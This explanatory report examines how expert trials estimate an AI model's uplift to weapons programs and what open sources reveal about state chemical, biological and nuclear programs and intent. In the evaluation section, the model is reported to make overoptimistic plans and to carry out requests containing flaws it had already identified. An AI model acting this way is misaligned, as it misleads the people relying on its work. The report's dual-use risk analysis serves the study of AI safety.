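In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests on both, says that Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It concludes that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but that this judgment is much less clear than for earlier models.

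This claim is about attackers with money and trained staff, so a trial with undergraduates cannot test it. Anthropic used experts instead:

| Exercise | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a defense against a crop disease | Six biologists with doctorates, each working with an AI expert | Graders' estimate of how long the work would take without AI |
| Planning a catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user | No group without the model |
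| Planning around a novel chemical agent | Seven chemists with doctorates | Three chemists with only the internet |
| Review by biological and chemical weapons experts | Panels inside and outside Anthropic | The reviewers' own sense of what a specialist could provide |
| Modeling and designing RNA sequences | The model working alone | 57 skilled people from the American job market |

Anthropic considers the crop exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might cross the threshold. Each pair had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting rice against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, which suggests the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. But with only six pairs, generalists would take the top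 two places by chance one time in five if all the pairs were equally good.

The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average estimate of 72.5. The pairs did it in two days, about 36 times as fast as that average. But nobody did the work without AI, and the forecasts for the novice trial show that expert estimates of unaided performance can be far off.

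Only the chemical exercise had a control group doing the same work without the model. Anthropic reports significant uplift over that group, but it had only three people, so one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. In the biological scenario exercise, the teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

The reviewers' opinions are still some evidence. Several independently said the model did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. They also found that it made overoptimistic plans, carried out requests that contained flaws it had already identified, and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work. The evidence supports the claim that the model makes skilled people much faster at planning, but estimates of how much that improves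 a weapons program's chance of success rest on expert judgment.

Anthropic also makes a judgment about intent. It thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the unsafeguarded model, for example by stealing the model's files, but says it does not currently assess that such actors are prioritizing these attempts. The system card gives no evidence for that assessment. Anthropic may have relied on its own monitoring of hackers or on government briefings, but readers cannot check. In its 2025 article on biological risk, Anthropic acknowledged that governments have distinctive knowledge of the "plans and intentions" of threat actors.

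### What expert volunteers miss

Developers use expert volunteers as a proxy baseline because they cannot measure the group they care about. Chemists with doctorates in different countries probably know much of the same chemistry, so the proxy captures general scientific skill fairly well, but it misses what a weapons program has accumulated.

A program may already employ the specialists the model would replace. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a team that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts. If such an expert has worked in the program for ten years, the team doesn't need to recruit one, although the model might still save the expert time. A state may also hold unpublished results from decades of its own experiments. The reviewers found that Mythos 5 mostly recombined published knowledge, so the state's scientists may learn less from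 it than the volunteers did. In both cases, the expert trials would overstate the uplift for the program.

The exercises could also understate how much a state program would gain. Anthropic found that people with more expertise benefited more from the model. A state laboratory can also test the model's suggestions and discard the bad ones, which nobody could do in a 16-hour paper exercise. But each pair in the crop exercise included an AI expert, and Anthropic says performance drops quickly when users steer the model badly. A program whose scientists have little experience with AI might gain less than the volunteers did.

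The value of saved time depends on what is delaying a program. Suppose a program needs five years, or about 1,250 working days, and AI cuts one planning job from 72.5 days to two. If the scientists do that job once, the program finishes less than 6% sooner. If they have to redo the plan after each of ten failed tests, AI saves about 700 days, more than half the total. If the program is waiting for a factory, faster planning may save no time. The same test result is consistent with all three cases, and recruiting more volunteers would not help determine which one applies.

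A developer could learn more from expert trials by running them from several starting points. One team might begin with nothing, another with a working agent but no means of delivering it, and a third with a finished weapon that it wants to produce with fewer staff. Each would have a control group without AI. Developers could then measure the uplift at each stage without secret intelligence, but they would still have to find out which stage a real program had reached.

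## What do open sources show about which states keep chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programs?

Open sources show fairly well which states keep such programs, but much less about how advanced each program is. The fullest public list is in the U.S. State Department's annual report to Congress, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). A section of the U.S. Code, *Annual report to Congress*, makes the report due by April 15 and requires the head of American intelligence to agree with it. The latest edition came out in April 2025 and covers events up to the end of 2024. No 2026 edition appears to be public.

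In this report the department judges whether states keep their treaties, so a state that has weapons without breaking a treaty may not appear. India, Pakistan and, by most accounts, Israel have nuclear weapons but never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the nuclear chapter has no section on any of them. The department also reviews American conduct and finds that the United States kept all its obligations.

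### What the official wording means

The department calls something a "violation" when it has determined that a state broke a legally binding obligation. It uses "compliance concern" when it has reason to believe that a state may have done so but the facts or the law are uncertain. Its findings also rely on several other phrases:

| Wording | Example | What Washington is claiming |
|---|---|---|
| "assesses that" | Russia maintains an offensive biological program | Its analysts reached this judgment, usually from incomplete evidence |
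| "in violation" | North Korea and the Biological Weapons Convention | The state broke the treaty |
| "concerns" | China's research on toxins | The state may have broken the treaty |
| "does not have sufficient information to determine" | Whether China got rid of its old biological program | Nothing either way |
| "cannot certify" | Russia and the New START nuclear treaty in 2024 | Washington will not vouch for the state |
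| "certifies" non-compliance | Russia and Syria in 2018, on chemical weapons | The state broke the treaty |

"Assesses" is the hardest of these to use in a calculation. The department uses none of the intelligence agencies' standard likelihood terms for its findings that Russia and North Korea have biological weapons programs, so a reader can't tell whether the analysts think these findings are 75% or 95% likely to be right.

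When the Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty and New START, it required regular reports on whether other members were complying. In its *Condition (10)(C) Report* for 2017, the State Department could not certify that Iran had declared its chemical production facilities, its past transfers of chemical weapons or its stockpile. The department can use that wording when it only lacks information, so it does not mean that anyone had found a stockpile. Russia and Syria were in the same category that year. In March 2018, an attacker used a military-grade nerve agent on two people in the United Kingdom. In its report for 2018, the department certified that Russia and Syria were breaking the chemical weapons treaty, citing that attack and Syria's continuing use of chemical weapons.

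The word "program" also covers a wide range of activity. For biological weapons, the department defines it as an effort approved by a state's leaders to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain agents for possible use as a weapon. That definition would include both a few scientists ordered to do research and a factory with a large stockpile.

### Findings on five states

The table gives the public American position on the five states that come up most often. The 2025 edition refers readers to a separate report for chemical weapons, so the chemical column relies on the reports for 2017 and 2018 and on *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022), which summarizes the 2022 edition.

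| State | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive program, in violation | Certified as non-compliant in 2018 | Openly nuclear-armed. Washington "cannot certify" that it kept New START in 2024 |
| North Korea | Has an offensive program, in violation | Outside the treaty, so no finding | Six tests, the last in 2017, and continued production of material for weapons |
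| China | Concerns about toxin research | No conclusion in 2022 | Openly nuclear-armed. Concerns about secret tests |
| Iran | Concerns about research with military uses | Not certified in 2017, failed to meet its commitments in 2022 | Made no weapon in 2024, but violated its duty to accept inspections |
| Syria, under Bashar al-Assad | No section | Certified as non-compliant in 2018 | In violation over a reactor it never declared |

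In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons program. The U.S. State Department assesses that Russia absorbed this program instead of dismantling it. It cites multimillion-dollar renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons. It adds that Russia's annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention never mention its military sites, and that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program. Russia denies the charge. Vorontsov (2024), in *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov, Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, told the treaty's members that his country "consistently implements all of its provisions".

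The renovations and secrecy are good grounds for suspicion, but a state modernizing a purely defensive laboratory might do the same. The department goes much further and describes a "highly capable" program that can produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. Its public text gives no direct evidence for this claim, the part of its assessment that would matter most for a baseline.

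North Korea told the other treaty members in 1990 that it had nothing relevant to report, and it has sent no declaration since. The department assesses that it has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. The department also says, based partly on statements by the country's own academy of sciences, that North Korean scientists can edit genes, and that the country could probably deliver biological agents with sprayers or poison pens. North Korea has used such devices to deliver chemical weapons. In 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, half-brother of the country's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. The United States blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. The government does publicize its nuclear program, and in September 2024 state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a uranium enrichment plant.

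China has submitted a declaration every year since 1989, and none has mentioned an offensive program. The department assesses that China had such a program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and reports that China weaponized six agents, including those that cause anthrax and plague. The department is more cautious about the present, but it calls it a concern that Chinese military medical institutes study toxins in ways that could serve a weapons program.

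The department writes that Iran "has not abandoned its intention" to research biological agents for offensive purposes, but also says it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open. Iran has told treaty members that it carried out only some defensive studies. In March 2024 Iran said it had declared all its nuclear material and activities, although inspectors had found unexplained particles of processed uranium at two sites. This information predates the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, so the 2025 edition is a poor guide to what remains of the nuclear program. The amount of uranium also does not show whether Iran's leaders wanted a bomb.

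### Countries that left the list

The list of suspected biological programs has changed a good deal. The 2005 edition also discussed Cuba and Syria, but the 2025 edition has no biological section on either. Cuba was dropped at least partly because the standard of proof changed. In 2004, after the failure to find banned weapons in Iraq, American intelligence agencies reviewed their evidence and concluded that it was no longer clear that Cuba had an active program. The 2025 edition does not explain why Syria was dropped. Syria had signed but not ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which gave the department less of a legal basis for a finding, but that was also true in 2005.

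A country can also disappear from the public edition even if the agencies' views haven't changed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), Russia was the only country the 2018 edition covered under the biological treaty, and the 2019 edition included others. Yet the State Department now writes that it has addressed Iran's compliance every year since 1993. If both accounts are right, the department probably put its 2018 finding on Iran in a classified annex.

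The wording has become stronger for some states. Loftis (2020), in *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*, noted tougher language on China, Iran and Russia. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*, dates the first explicit assessment that Russia maintained an offensive program to 2021. The Russian program probably did not begin that year. The change could reflect new intelligence or a greater willingness to publish old intelligence, and outsiders have no good way to tell which.

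### What inspectors found in Syria

Syria is the best test of how much outsiders can learn about a hidden weapons program, because inspectors examined its program for years before its government fell. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed many civilians in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed. The Assad government said it kept chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

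The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, never accepted that account as complete. Its staff found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and a separate team investigated who had carried out particular attacks. By January 2026 this team had attributed seven attacks in five reports, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The team found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine and that Islamic State had used sulfur mustard. The inspectors could visit sites and test samples, so these findings did not depend on trusting American intelligence.

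After Assad fled in December 2024, the new government let inspectors into places they had never been able to enter. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's representative to the OPCW put the number at more than 70 and said ingredients for sarin were also found. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reported that Syria added a production facility and two storage facilities to its declaration in June. In August it destroyed 42 bombs under OPCW supervision. Defence24 points out that these bombs were empty, so the operation eliminated a means of delivery but no sarin.

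The inspectors' suspicions were therefore correct, but they could not say how much was missing, and they still can't. Only seven of the 26 questions they have raised about the declaration since 2014 have been answered. A UN disarmament official told the Security Council in March 2026 that more than a hundred other sites may have played a part in the program, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). If all of them did, Syria had about five times as many sites as it declared. This large uncertainty remains even though the program has an inspectorate, laboratory samples and a cooperative new government. No state on the American list offers all three for biological weapons.

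Russia, which was Assad's ally, disputes even the attributions. Its UN ambassador said in September 2026 that he had "reasonable doubts" about findings against the former government (The National, *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*, 2026). The current Syrian government accepts that its predecessor hid weapons and is preparing to try 18 suspects. It has political reasons to blame Assad, but it also handed over the munitions, and inspectors examined them.

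### Attacks as evidence of a program

Some evidence about Russia comes from chemical traces. In July 2025 the U.S. delegation to the OPCW (2025) said the organization had repeatedly confirmed chemical agents in munitions from the front line in Ukraine. It accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent that armies used in the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence agencies have made similar accusations, and Russia denies them. The OPCW's technical visits to Ukraine can identify a chemical but not who used it. Ukraine has asked for a team like the one that investigated attacks in Syria, and the request may need support from most member states, according to a report reprinted in CBW Magazine (2025).

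The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later, in the *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), published by the Swedish government, the five governments said that their national laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body, and that poisoning was "highly likely" to have caused his death. According to Meduza's *Russia killed opposition leader Alexey Navalny using a rare dart frog toxin* (2026), the samples had been smuggled out of Russia, and several laboratories reached the same result independently. RTHK's *Russia's Navalny poisoned with frog toxin* (2026) reported that Moscow called the accusation propaganda.

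The agreement between laboratories makes a simple testing error unlikely. It does not rule out a mistake or tampering before the samples reached them, and readers have to trust the five governments about that. The argument that the Russian state was responsible relies instead on Navalny being in Russian custody and on Russia having the means and the motive.

These two cases are better evidence of intent than of the size of a program, since they suggest that Russia's leaders will accept the use of banned poisons. They reveal little about size because poisoning one prisoner takes a tiny quantity, and a state could do it without a factory, an army unit or any plan to attack a city. Chloropicrin is more than a century old, and an army does not need an AI system's help to use it.

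### Why nuclear programs are easier to see

A nuclear program needs reactors or enrichment plants, and the material it handles leaves particles behind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimated in October 2024 that Iran had 182.3 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The estimate could be that precise because Iran had declared the stockpile and inspectors could measure it. North Korea gives inspectors no access, but the agency could still report that a reactor at Yongbyon shut down from mid-August to mid-October 2024, long enough to replace its fuel. In the same American report, the department could not establish what orders Iran's biologists had.

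Purchases can also be evidence of a weapons program. According to the Washington Times (2026), congressional researchers found that Chinese companies continue to sell nuclear and missile goods to Russia, North Korea and Iran. Purchases of biological laboratory equipment are harder to interpret, because hospitals and vaccine makers buy much of the same equipment.

Even nuclear claims can be hard to settle. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He said China had used decoupling, a technique that weakens an explosion's seismic signal. Newsday reported that another official, Christopher Yeaw, later cited a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, recorded by a monitoring station in Kazakhstan, and called it a probable explosion. But Robert Floyd, who heads the international organization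 that monitors the test ban, said its analysts had found no event on that date consistent with a nuclear test, according to Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). China denies the accusation.

The Chinese case is still easier to examine than the accusations about biological weapons, because the dispute is about a specific recording that other governments can analyze. It is also a reason for caution about the compliance report. In the 2025 edition, the department said it had identified no new problems with nuclear testing "for the unclassified Compliance Report", although the alleged test was by then almost five years old.

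Public knowledge of Russia's nuclear forces has worsened. New START limited the warheads that Russia and the United States could deploy and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The U.S. State Department (2025) said in its last report on the treaty that, without Russia's notifications, it lacked a principal means of learning about changes to Russia's missiles and bombers.

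Chemical programs are harder to detect than nuclear ones and easier to detect than biological ones. Their factories can resemble ordinary chemical plants, but the weapons leave residues, shells and victims that inspectors can test. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also had to declare their stockpiles, and the United States destroyed the last declared one in July 2023. But inspectors can count only what a state shows them or what they find, and Syria's declaration proved incomplete.

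The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Its members promise to exchange information every year, but only a little over 110 of the 186 did so in 2024, and nobody checks the declarations. The treaty's working group had compliance and verification on its agenda when it met in Geneva in August 2026 (CBW Events, 2026), but states have been arguing about verification for decades. Satellite images can show that Russia has put up new buildings at Sergiyev Posad, but a laboratory that makes vaccines may look the same from above as one that makes weapons.

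### How open is the open evidence?

Much of the public evidence on these programs comes from secret intelligence, published without its sources. The State Department says it relies on evidence from the intelligence agencies and that some findings appear only in Secret or Top Secret annexes. Several chapters of its report include a note that more information may exist at a higher classification. The public finding that North Korea has an offensive biological program, for example, could rest on an informant, an intercepted message or a guess about a building's purpose.

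FAS argued in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* that the report's 2020 edition accused other states while offering little evidence. Even when evidence is left out to protect a source, readers have to decide how far to trust the intelligence agencies, whose record on such questions, including in Iraq, is mixed.

Press coverage can make the evidence look more independent than it is. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports the State Department's finding. An analyst who counted the State Department's report and ten articles about it as eleven sources would be counting one source eleven times. The same error could easily occur when a search engine or an AI model collects statements about North Korea's program.

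Claims can also become stronger when they are repeated. The department wrote in 2025 that China "probably is capable of using" publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort". The newspaper thus reported an attempt where the department had described only a probable capability, a difference that matters when estimating AI misuse.

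Evidence that originates outside the intelligence agencies is valuable even when it covers less than their own, because other experts can test a uranium particle, a shell from a battlefield or a seismic recording. Governments still control access to many of the samples, but a false claim is more likely to be exposed when several laboratories have examined the same material.

### What an AI estimate can take from the public record

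Open sources supply a rough list of states for the threat term of an estimate. An analyst could reasonably treat Russia and North Korea as probably having biological weapons programs, Iran and China as uncertain cases, and Syria as a country now giving up a recent chemical weapons program. The list of states with nuclear weapons programs is firmer. The chemical list extends beyond these five states, since the United States has also accused Myanmar of failing to meet its treaty commitments and Sudan of using chemical weapons.

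The list is much less useful for estimating marginal uplift. The invented AI system from earlier gave 30 percentage points of uplift to a state starting from nothing and zero to a state that already had the weapon. Suppose an analyst reads the finding on North Korea and puts the chance that it has a program at 90%. She has no idea whether the program has finished this particular weapon, so she puts that chance at 50%. If she counts the uplift as zero where there is no program, her average estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 30, or 13.5 points. Proof that the program exists would raise the estimate only to 15, while learning whether it had finished the weapon would change the estimate to zero or 30. The compliance report mostly helps establish whether the program exists, which affects the estimate less.

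Open sources seldom show which agents a program is currently working on, its budget or its staff size. The list of China's six weaponized agents is unusually specific, but it describes a program that may have ended more than thirty years ago. The department calls North Korea's program "dedicated" and "national-level", terms that could describe a program the size of South Africa's or one many times larger.

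Open sources give a few hints about what these programs lack. The department says that North Korea improves its capabilities by buying biological equipment and materials and by working with other countries on science that has both civilian and military uses. In June 2024 North Korea signed a treaty with Russia that promises cooperation in fields including biology and artificial intelligence. In 2024 the United States also sanctioned three organizations and two people who bought items for Russian military institutes involved in chemical and biological weapons. Foreign purchases suggest what a program cannot make at home, but the compliance report does not list the items. The department does describe a shortage in its chapter on China, which it says probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. A chatbot that explains laboratory methods would not fix that shortage,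 but an AI system that helped engineers design the equipment might.

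## Why is intent harder to judge than capability?

Intent is harder to judge than capability because it depends on what people have decided, and they may not have decided anything when an analyst tries to assess it. A weapons program at least leaves physical traces that outsiders can sometimes find.

The American political scientist J. David Singer set out how the two combine in a 1958 article on disarmament. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces a rule that defense analysts still use to his formula:

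> perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer multiplies capability by intent, so the perceived threat disappears if either one falls to zero. He wanted to reduce capability by transferring weapons to the United Nations. But Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat faded because the Soviet Union's collapse removed the intent, even though Russia kept many of the missiles.

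Singer's formula describes how threatened a government feels, which may differ from how much danger it is in. The formula has no units, but capability roughly corresponds to the chance of success in the AI formula, and intent to the attempt rate. If an analyst could be wrong by a factor of two about capability and ten about intent, the product could be wrong by a factor of twenty. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how governments misread each other, argued in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) that it is generally easier to judge how much harm a state can do than whether it will carry out its threats.

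### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets from mysteries. A secret is a hidden fact that a spy could steal, such as the number of warheads on a missile. A mystery is a question that no source can settle, because the answer depends on choices nobody has made yet. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the council that writes the American agencies' joint estimates, draws a similar line between puzzles and mysteries in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. He thinks the Soviet arsenal was a puzzle and the terrorist threat is a mystery. A Fox News column from before the 2003 invasion of Iraq cites the outcome of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms as another mystery. Neither Gorbachev nor the KGB knew how the reforms would end, so the CIA could not have stolen the answer.

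A leader's intent can be a secret, if he has decided and is hiding his decision, or a mystery, if he has not yet decided. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a leader has secretly ordered a weapon, a 30% chance that he has ruled it out, and a 50% chance that he is undecided and equally likely to go either way. The overall chance that he will go ahead is 20% plus half of 50%, or 45%. A report from a perfectly placed spy would move that estimate to 100% or zero if the leader has decided, but only to 50% if he is undecided.

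The analyst would still know from that report to watch for anything that might push the leader toward one choice. Treverton recommends this approach to mysteries, in which the analyst identifies the factors that matter and considers how they have interacted before.

### What hides an intention

A leader can order a weapon in a single conversation, and satellite images will show nothing until people act on the order. For nuclear weapons, detecting the work at that point may be soon enough. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in October 2024 that he was reasonably confident the United States would notice Iranian work on a weapon fairly early. The same confidence would be harder to justify for biological weapons, because work on them can take place in a laboratory that looks like any other.

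Intent can also change much faster than capability. In March 2026, ODNI (2026) told the Senate that a hostile government in Iran would need years to rebuild its missile and drone forces. Weeks earlier, an airstrike had killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which immediately made even a perfect assessment of his intentions out of date. Power passed to his son, whose views on nuclear weapons were unclear.

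Leaders also lie about what they want. Adolf Hitler gave British ministers private assurances that some of them believed. Others may exaggerate their hostility to frighten an enemy. According to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said on Iranian television in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defense minister, he would support building a nuclear bomb. He may have meant it, or he may have wanted Israel and the United States to worry. Political scientists call such statements "cheap talk" because someone with either motive could make them without giving anything up.

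Officials in the same government may want different things. *Cornered and wounded, will Iran now go for a nuclear bomb?* (Salem and Gharagozlou, 2026) reports that Khamenei resisted pressure from inside his own government for years. In 2024 the commander responsible for guarding Iran's nuclear sites warned that a change of nuclear policy was "likely and conceivable". A foreign analyst who heard only the commander could have mistaken his view for the state's. Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to see another government's behavior as more centralized and planned than it is.

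Analysts also interpret evidence through what they already believe. Someone who thinks leaders start wars to distract from trouble at home will treat riots in a rival's capital as a warning, while a colleague without that theory will ignore them. The two would still disagree if they had every secret report on the riots.

### Which signals leaders and agencies trust

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence people use to judge an adversary's intentions. Her article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), which preceded her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to test three explanations. The first is that observers look at the adversary's military strength. The second is that they look at actions that burden or constrain the adversary, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty.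 The third is that they attend to signals selectively, with leaders relying on vivid personal impressions and intelligence agencies on what they are organized to count. Her three cases mostly support the third.

| Case | What moved political leaders | What intelligence reports relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Nazi Germany, 1930s | Meetings with Hitler and his private assurances | The speed of German rearmament |
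| The Carter administration and the Soviet Union | Prior beliefs and, for President Jimmy Carter, the shock of the invasion of Afghanistan | The Soviet nuclear buildup |
| Ronald Reagan's second term | Reagan's private meetings with Gorbachev | Soviet nuclear forces |

Leaders who saw the same events disagreed about Soviet intentions. Even after the Soviets invaded Afghanistan, Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still thought they were merely opportunists. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, still believed the Soviets wanted to expand even after Gorbachev had made major concessions.

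Agencies that counted weapons still struggled to judge intent. In April 1938, the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November, the British military attaché in Berlin predicted that Germany would probably go to war in the autumn of 1939, when its army would reach peak efficiency. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Both forecasts inferred intent from military readiness, but their dates were more than two years apart.

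Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in American estimates of the Soviet Union. Analysts assumed certain Soviet intentions when they projected future forces, then used the projections as evidence of those intentions. Similarly, an analyst who already believes that a state wants biological weapons may classify an ambiguous vaccine plant as a weapons plant and then cite the plant as proof that the state wants them.

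Yarhi-Milo's evidence has limits. Britain's Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff may have counted divisions partly because that was their job. All three cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships. She did not assess whether the observers were right, so her findings show which signals people rely on, not which work best. Chamberlain's trust in his personal impressions misled him, but Reagan's impression of Gorbachev was probably a better guide than Weinberger's refusal to change his mind.

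### Iran in 2025 and 2026

International inspectors could measure Iran's uranium but could not determine what the country's leaders planned to do with it. By June 13, 2025, just before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, more than double the amount it had the previous October, according to Euronews' *Hat Iran den Bau von Atomwaffen genehmigt?* (2025). No other state without nuclear weapons had ever enriched uranium to that level, and with further enrichment the stockpile would be enough for several bombs.

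Uranium enriched to 60% has few civilian uses, so Iran's leaders probably wanted at least the option of a bomb. It is much less clear whether they had decided to build one.

| Date | Who made the claim | Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group | Khamenei had ordered the Revolutionary Guards to finish a bomb faster | None that anyone independent has confirmed |
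| March 2025 | American intelligence agencies | Iran was not building a weapon, and Khamenei had not restarted the program he suspended in 2003 | Classified |
| December 2025 | ISPI, an Italian think tank | In October, Khamenei had approved work on compact warheads for missiles | Unnamed sources in Tehran |
| March 2026 | Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister | He did not yet know the new leader's position | His own place in the government |
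| July 2026 | American officials, through the press | The new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wanted a bomb more than his father had | Intelligence mostly from before the war |

The exile group wants the Iranian government to fall, and the American assessment five months later contradicted the group's claim. ISPI's claim deserves somewhat more weight because all its sources in earlier years had denied any such decision. But its sources might have wanted foreigners to believe that Iran was close to a deterrent. ISPI also reported that Khamenei had not approved enrichment above 60%, so the uranium would have looked the same before and after his decision.

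The American agencies' public statements are hard to interpret even when they come from the same official. In a text submitted to the Senate in March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said that Iran had made no efforts to rebuild its enrichment capability since the American attacks of June 2025. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she told a House committee that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and "maintained the intention to rebuild". "No efforts" and "trying to recover" are difficult to reconcile, although a government can intend to rebuild without having started. Both statements concern enrichment, and on the bomb, Gabbard said in the Senate text only that the agencies were watching for signs of what Iran's leaders would authorize.

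By July, American agencies believed that Mojtaba Khamenei was more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father had been, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. Avaz's *Američke obavještajne službe tvrde* adds the officials' warning that most of their information about his views came from before the war, which had left him badly wounded and communicating little. He had also never publicly called for a bomb. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) put the claim more strongly, although wanting a weapon is different from working on one. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons* later described a wider change among the country's leaders.

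Physical evidence from the same month was ambiguous too. Iran had moved some centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into a deep underground complex. American officials thought Iran mainly wanted to protect them from bombs, but the move could also be a first step toward enriching again.

There is fairly good evidence that opinion in Tehran shifted toward a bomb, but the public evidence that anyone ordered one is weak. Part of the answer may have been unknowable at the time. Foreign Minister Araghchi told Al Jazeera that he expected little change but had to wait for the new leader's views. He had reasons to be evasive, but if he was being honest, a spy in his office would have learned nothing more. Two analysts could both have cited evidence from the table and put the chance of a decision at 10% and 60%, and their estimates of the harm from AI assistance to an Iranian bomb program would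 then differ sixfold.

### Planning by capability alone

Some strategists avoid judging intent by assuming the worst of any state able to attack. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that states have no higher authority to protect them and cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so they should judge a rival by its power. This approach has advantages because defenses take years to build, while a friendly government can fall in a week. Preparing for an attack that never comes also usually does less harm than failing to prepare for one that does.

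Yarhi-Milo found that leaders did not treat an adversary's weapons as the main evidence of its long-term aims in any of her cases. This may sometimes be wise, since acting on the worst assumption can make it come true. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, told CNN that Iranian opinion had moved sharply toward a bomb because two nuclear-armed states had bombed the country during negotiations. Iran also changed leaders, so nobody can say how much of the shift came from the bombing.

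Assuming the worst of everyone who has the capability works much worse for individuals than for states. In Righetti's model, a planner who did this would prepare for nearly a million attackers able to engineer a virus with AI. The same model implies about one attack with a working virus every 18 years, because almost everyone who could carry one out doesn't want to.

AI companies already plan largely by capability. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model would enable people to do, so the companies can apply them without estimating how many people would try. Planning this way makes sense when a safeguard imposes little burden, such as refusing a narrow set of dangerous questions, but not when it would also block thousands of legitimate biologists.

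### Lone individuals

A state's intent can leave traces in orders, budgets and arguments between officials, but a person acting alone needs none of these. If he tells nobody, an intelligence agency has no conversation to intercept and no accomplice to recruit as an informant.

American figures give a rough idea of how often plotters have no online contact with terrorists. ODNI reported that in 2025 police disrupted at least 15 Islamist plotters based in the United States, and that about half had some online contact with terrorists. It reported no such contact for the other half. These figures cover plots of all kinds and include only plotters whom police caught. Online contact probably makes a plotter easier to catch, so the share without it may be higher among those who escape notice.

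Few people have tried to make these weapons on their own, so analysts cannot learn much from a year without an attack. Treverton notes that when nothing happens, prevention may have worked, the country may have been lucky, or the threat may have been exaggerated.

### Do easier means create new intent?

Righetti expects AI to raise the attempt rate. Some of the additional attempts would come from people who already want to kill and would switch to a method that used to be too difficult. Others would come from people who had no plan to attack until an attack became possible.

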